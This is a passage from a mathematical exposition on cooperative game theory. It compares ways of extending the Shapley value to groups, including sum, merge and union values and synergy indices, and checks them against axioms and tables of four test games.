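The difference between measuring a group's total worth and measuring its synergy comes down to how a measure treats dummy players.

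Under the dummy player axiom above, a dummy adds her own worth to the value of any group she joins. Under the dummy axiom of Grabisch and Roubens, which Kępczyński and Skibski call the dummifying player axiom, any group of two or more that contains a dummy has value zero. No measure can satisfy both, since a group of two dummies, each worth 1, would need a value of 2 under the first axiom and 0 under the second.

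If we replace the dummy player axiom with the dummifying player axiom and keep the other four, we get what Kępczyński and Skibski call synergy semivalues:

$$\hat\varphi_S(v) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} w(s,t)\, m(T).$$

The argument again starts from $u_T$. If any member of $S$ is outside $T$, that member is a null player, so the group gets zero. This leaves only the coalitions $T$ that contain all of $S$, and for those $q = s$.

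Both classes use the same kind of table of weights, so each measure of worth has a counterpart that measures synergy:

| Weight $w(q,t)$ | Measure of worth | Measure of synergy |
|---|---|---|
| $q/t$ | Sum value | Group size times intersection value |
| $1/(t-q+1)$ | Merge value | Grabisch–Roubens index |
| $1/t$ | Union value | Intersection value |
| 1 if $q=t$, otherwise 0 | $v(S)$ | Dividend, $m(S)$ |
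| 1 | $v(N) - v(N \setminus S)$ | Joint difference with all outsiders present |

The synergy measure in the top row is the chaining interaction index. Kępczyński and Skibski find it surprising that the sum value has such a counterpart, since adding up individual values ignores how the members interact.

The two measures in each row of the table agree for single players and for any partnership, for the reason we saw with the merge value and the Grabisch–Roubens index. Every group is a partnership in $u_N$, so deciding what a group should get there determines the row but not the column. To choose between the columns, we need a game where part of the group can achieve something without the rest. In game D, where either of two lamps lights the room, the pair's merge value is 1 and its Grabisch–Roubens index is −1.

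For pairs, the union and intersection values add up to the sum of the two players' Shapley values. Kępczyński and Skibski prove that no other row that extends the Shapley value has this property. In the game $u_T$ with both players in $T$, the measures of worth and synergy both equal $w(2,t)$ and the Shapley values add up to $2/t$, so $w(2,t)$ must be $1/t$. This is a good reason to use these values for pairs, but it doesn't restrict the weights for larger groups.

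Rahwan and colleagues treat dummies in a third way, leaving a group's synergy unchanged when a dummy joins, which seems reasonable to them. In their example, player 1 makes 10 alone, player 2 makes 20, and together they make 1,000,000. Player 3 adds nothing to any group. Their measure gives 499,985 to both $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,2,3\}$, while the Grabisch–Roubens index falls from 999,970 to 0. The index is right if we want to know whether all three players interact at once, but its zero would mislead a teacher who wants to know whether a team did better than expected.

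### The value of all players together

Flores and colleagues show that the merge value of the full player set equals the sum of the players' individual values, a property they call coherence. If these values are Shapley values, the full player set therefore gets $v(N)$.

If $S = N$, every coalition lies inside the group, so the group gets $v(N)$ in every game only if $w(t,t) = 1$ for all $t$. Smaller groups must then also get the whole dividend of each coalition inside them. The sum and merge values satisfy the condition, but the union value, with $w(t,t) = 1/t$, does not.

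Coherence conflicts with group equality. In the game $u_{12}$, each player has a Shapley value of 1/2. Group equality gives the pair 1/2 too, whereas coherence gives it 1.

We could strengthen coherence by requiring the values to add up to $v(N)$ however we divide the players into groups. Kępczyński and Skibski say it is unclear how to extend efficiency to larger groups. Only the sum value would satisfy this version of efficiency, by the same subtraction as in the theorem about paying data owners.

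### Dummy coalitions

The dummy coalition axiom of Marichal and colleagues requires that a group which always adds exactly its own worth get that worth. This rules out both the sum and the union value. In game C, the pair $\{1,2\}$ always adds 1, but its union value is 5/6.

The requirement means that the weight $w(q,t)$ depends only on $t-q$, the number of coalition members outside the group. Group proportionality and group equality both violate this once single players get their Shapley values. For example, the coalition in $u_{12}$ has no members outside the pair $\{1,2\}$, so $w(2,2)$ must equal $w(1,1) = 1$, but group equality makes it 1/2.

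As in the case against merging, whether this counts against the sum and union values depends on whether the members are sure to act together.

### Monotone games

Marichal and colleagues also require that no group have a negative value in a monotone game. Kępczyński and Skibski require this only in positive games, so they call their axiom weak monotonicity. They point to game D, which is monotone even though the two players are worth no more together than either is alone. Because the players are worth less together than the sum of their separate worths, they see no reason why the pair's value must be positive.

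There is a good argument for letting a measure of synergy be negative in monotone games. A synergy semivalue gives the pair $w(2,2)$ in the game $u_{12}$ and $-w(2,2)$ in game D. Both games are monotone, so requiring the measure to be nonnegative in every monotone game would force $w(2,2)=0$. The pair would then get zero in $u_{12}$, even though neither player can achieve anything there without the other.

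It is less convincing as an argument about worth. The two lamps light the room, and removing both leaves it dark. In a monotone game, the sum, merge and union values are never negative, because each is a sum, with non-negative weights, of the amounts by which some players raise a coalition's worth. Weak monotonicity also admits values that are hard to defend. For example, if we gave single players their Shapley values but set $w(2,2) = 3$, the two lamps would be worth $1 + 1 - 3 = -1$.

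### Balanced contributions between groups

The strongest argument for the union value is balanced contributions, which requires two disjoint groups $S$ and $T$ to lose the same amount when the other leaves. Both losses come from coalitions with members in both groups. A coalition of $r$ players with dividend $m$, $q$ members in $S$ and $k$ in $T$ contributes $w(q,r)\,m$ to $S$'s loss and $w(k,r)\,m$ to $T$'s. The losses are equal in every game only if the weight does not depend on how many of a coalition's members are in the group.

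The exception is $w(r,r)$, because a coalition that lies entirely inside one group has no members in the other. Kępczyński and Skibski's axiom also covers overlapping groups, so it fixes $w(r,r)$ and leaves the union value as the only possibility. If we apply the axiom only to separate groups, we can set $w(r,r) = 1$ and keep $1/r$ for the other weights. The full player set then gets $v(N)$, single players still get their Shapley values, and separate groups still affect one another equally.

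This compromise has drawbacks. It gives a group its own worth plus one share of each dividend it earns with outsiders, so $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$ in game A tie again at 1. In game C, the pair $\{1,2\}$ gets $1 + 1/2 + 1/2 - 2/3 = 4/3$, although no coalition can produce more than 1.

Balanced contributions and the dummy coalition axiom can't both hold if single players get their Shapley values. Balanced contributions makes $w(q,t)$ equal to $w(1,t)$, and the dummy coalition axiom makes it equal to $w(1,t-q+1)$. If $q = t$, then $w(1,t) = w(1,1) = 1$, so every weight is 1. The only group semivalue that satisfies both is the external value, $v(N) - v(N \setminus S)$.

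| Property | Sum | Merge | Union | $v(S)$ | $v(N) - v(N \setminus S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value for single players | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| $v(N)$ for all players together | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Worth for a dummy coalition | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Never negative in a monotone game | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Balanced contributions between any two groups | no | no | yes | no | yes |
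| Same value for every group in $u_N$ | no | no | yes | no | yes |

The external value has every property in the table except agreement with the Shapley value. It avoids the conflicts because it is calculated with all outsiders present, so there is nothing to average. But it gives each lamp in game D a value of 0, since the other lamp is always present, and each of ten indispensable players a value of 1. Anyone who rejects these values for single players has to accept one of the conflicts for groups.

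### The five measures on the four test games

The three group values and the two synergy measures each extend the Shapley value differently, and all five give different values for $\{1,2\}$ in game C. In game B, where every group is a partnership, the merge value equals the Grabisch–Roubens index and the union value equals the intersection value.

| Group | Sum value | Merge value | Union value | Grabisch–Roubens index | Intersection value |
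|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{1,2\}$ in A, two pairs | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $\{1,3\}$ in A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All four players in A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $\{1,2\}$ in B, unanimity | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| All three players in B | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| $\{1,2\}$ in C, majority | 2/3 | 1 | 5/6 | 0 | −1/6 |
| All three players in C | 1 | 1 | 5/6 | −2 | −2/3 |
| $\{1,2\}$ in D, substitutes | 1 | 1 | 3/2 | −1 | −1/2 |
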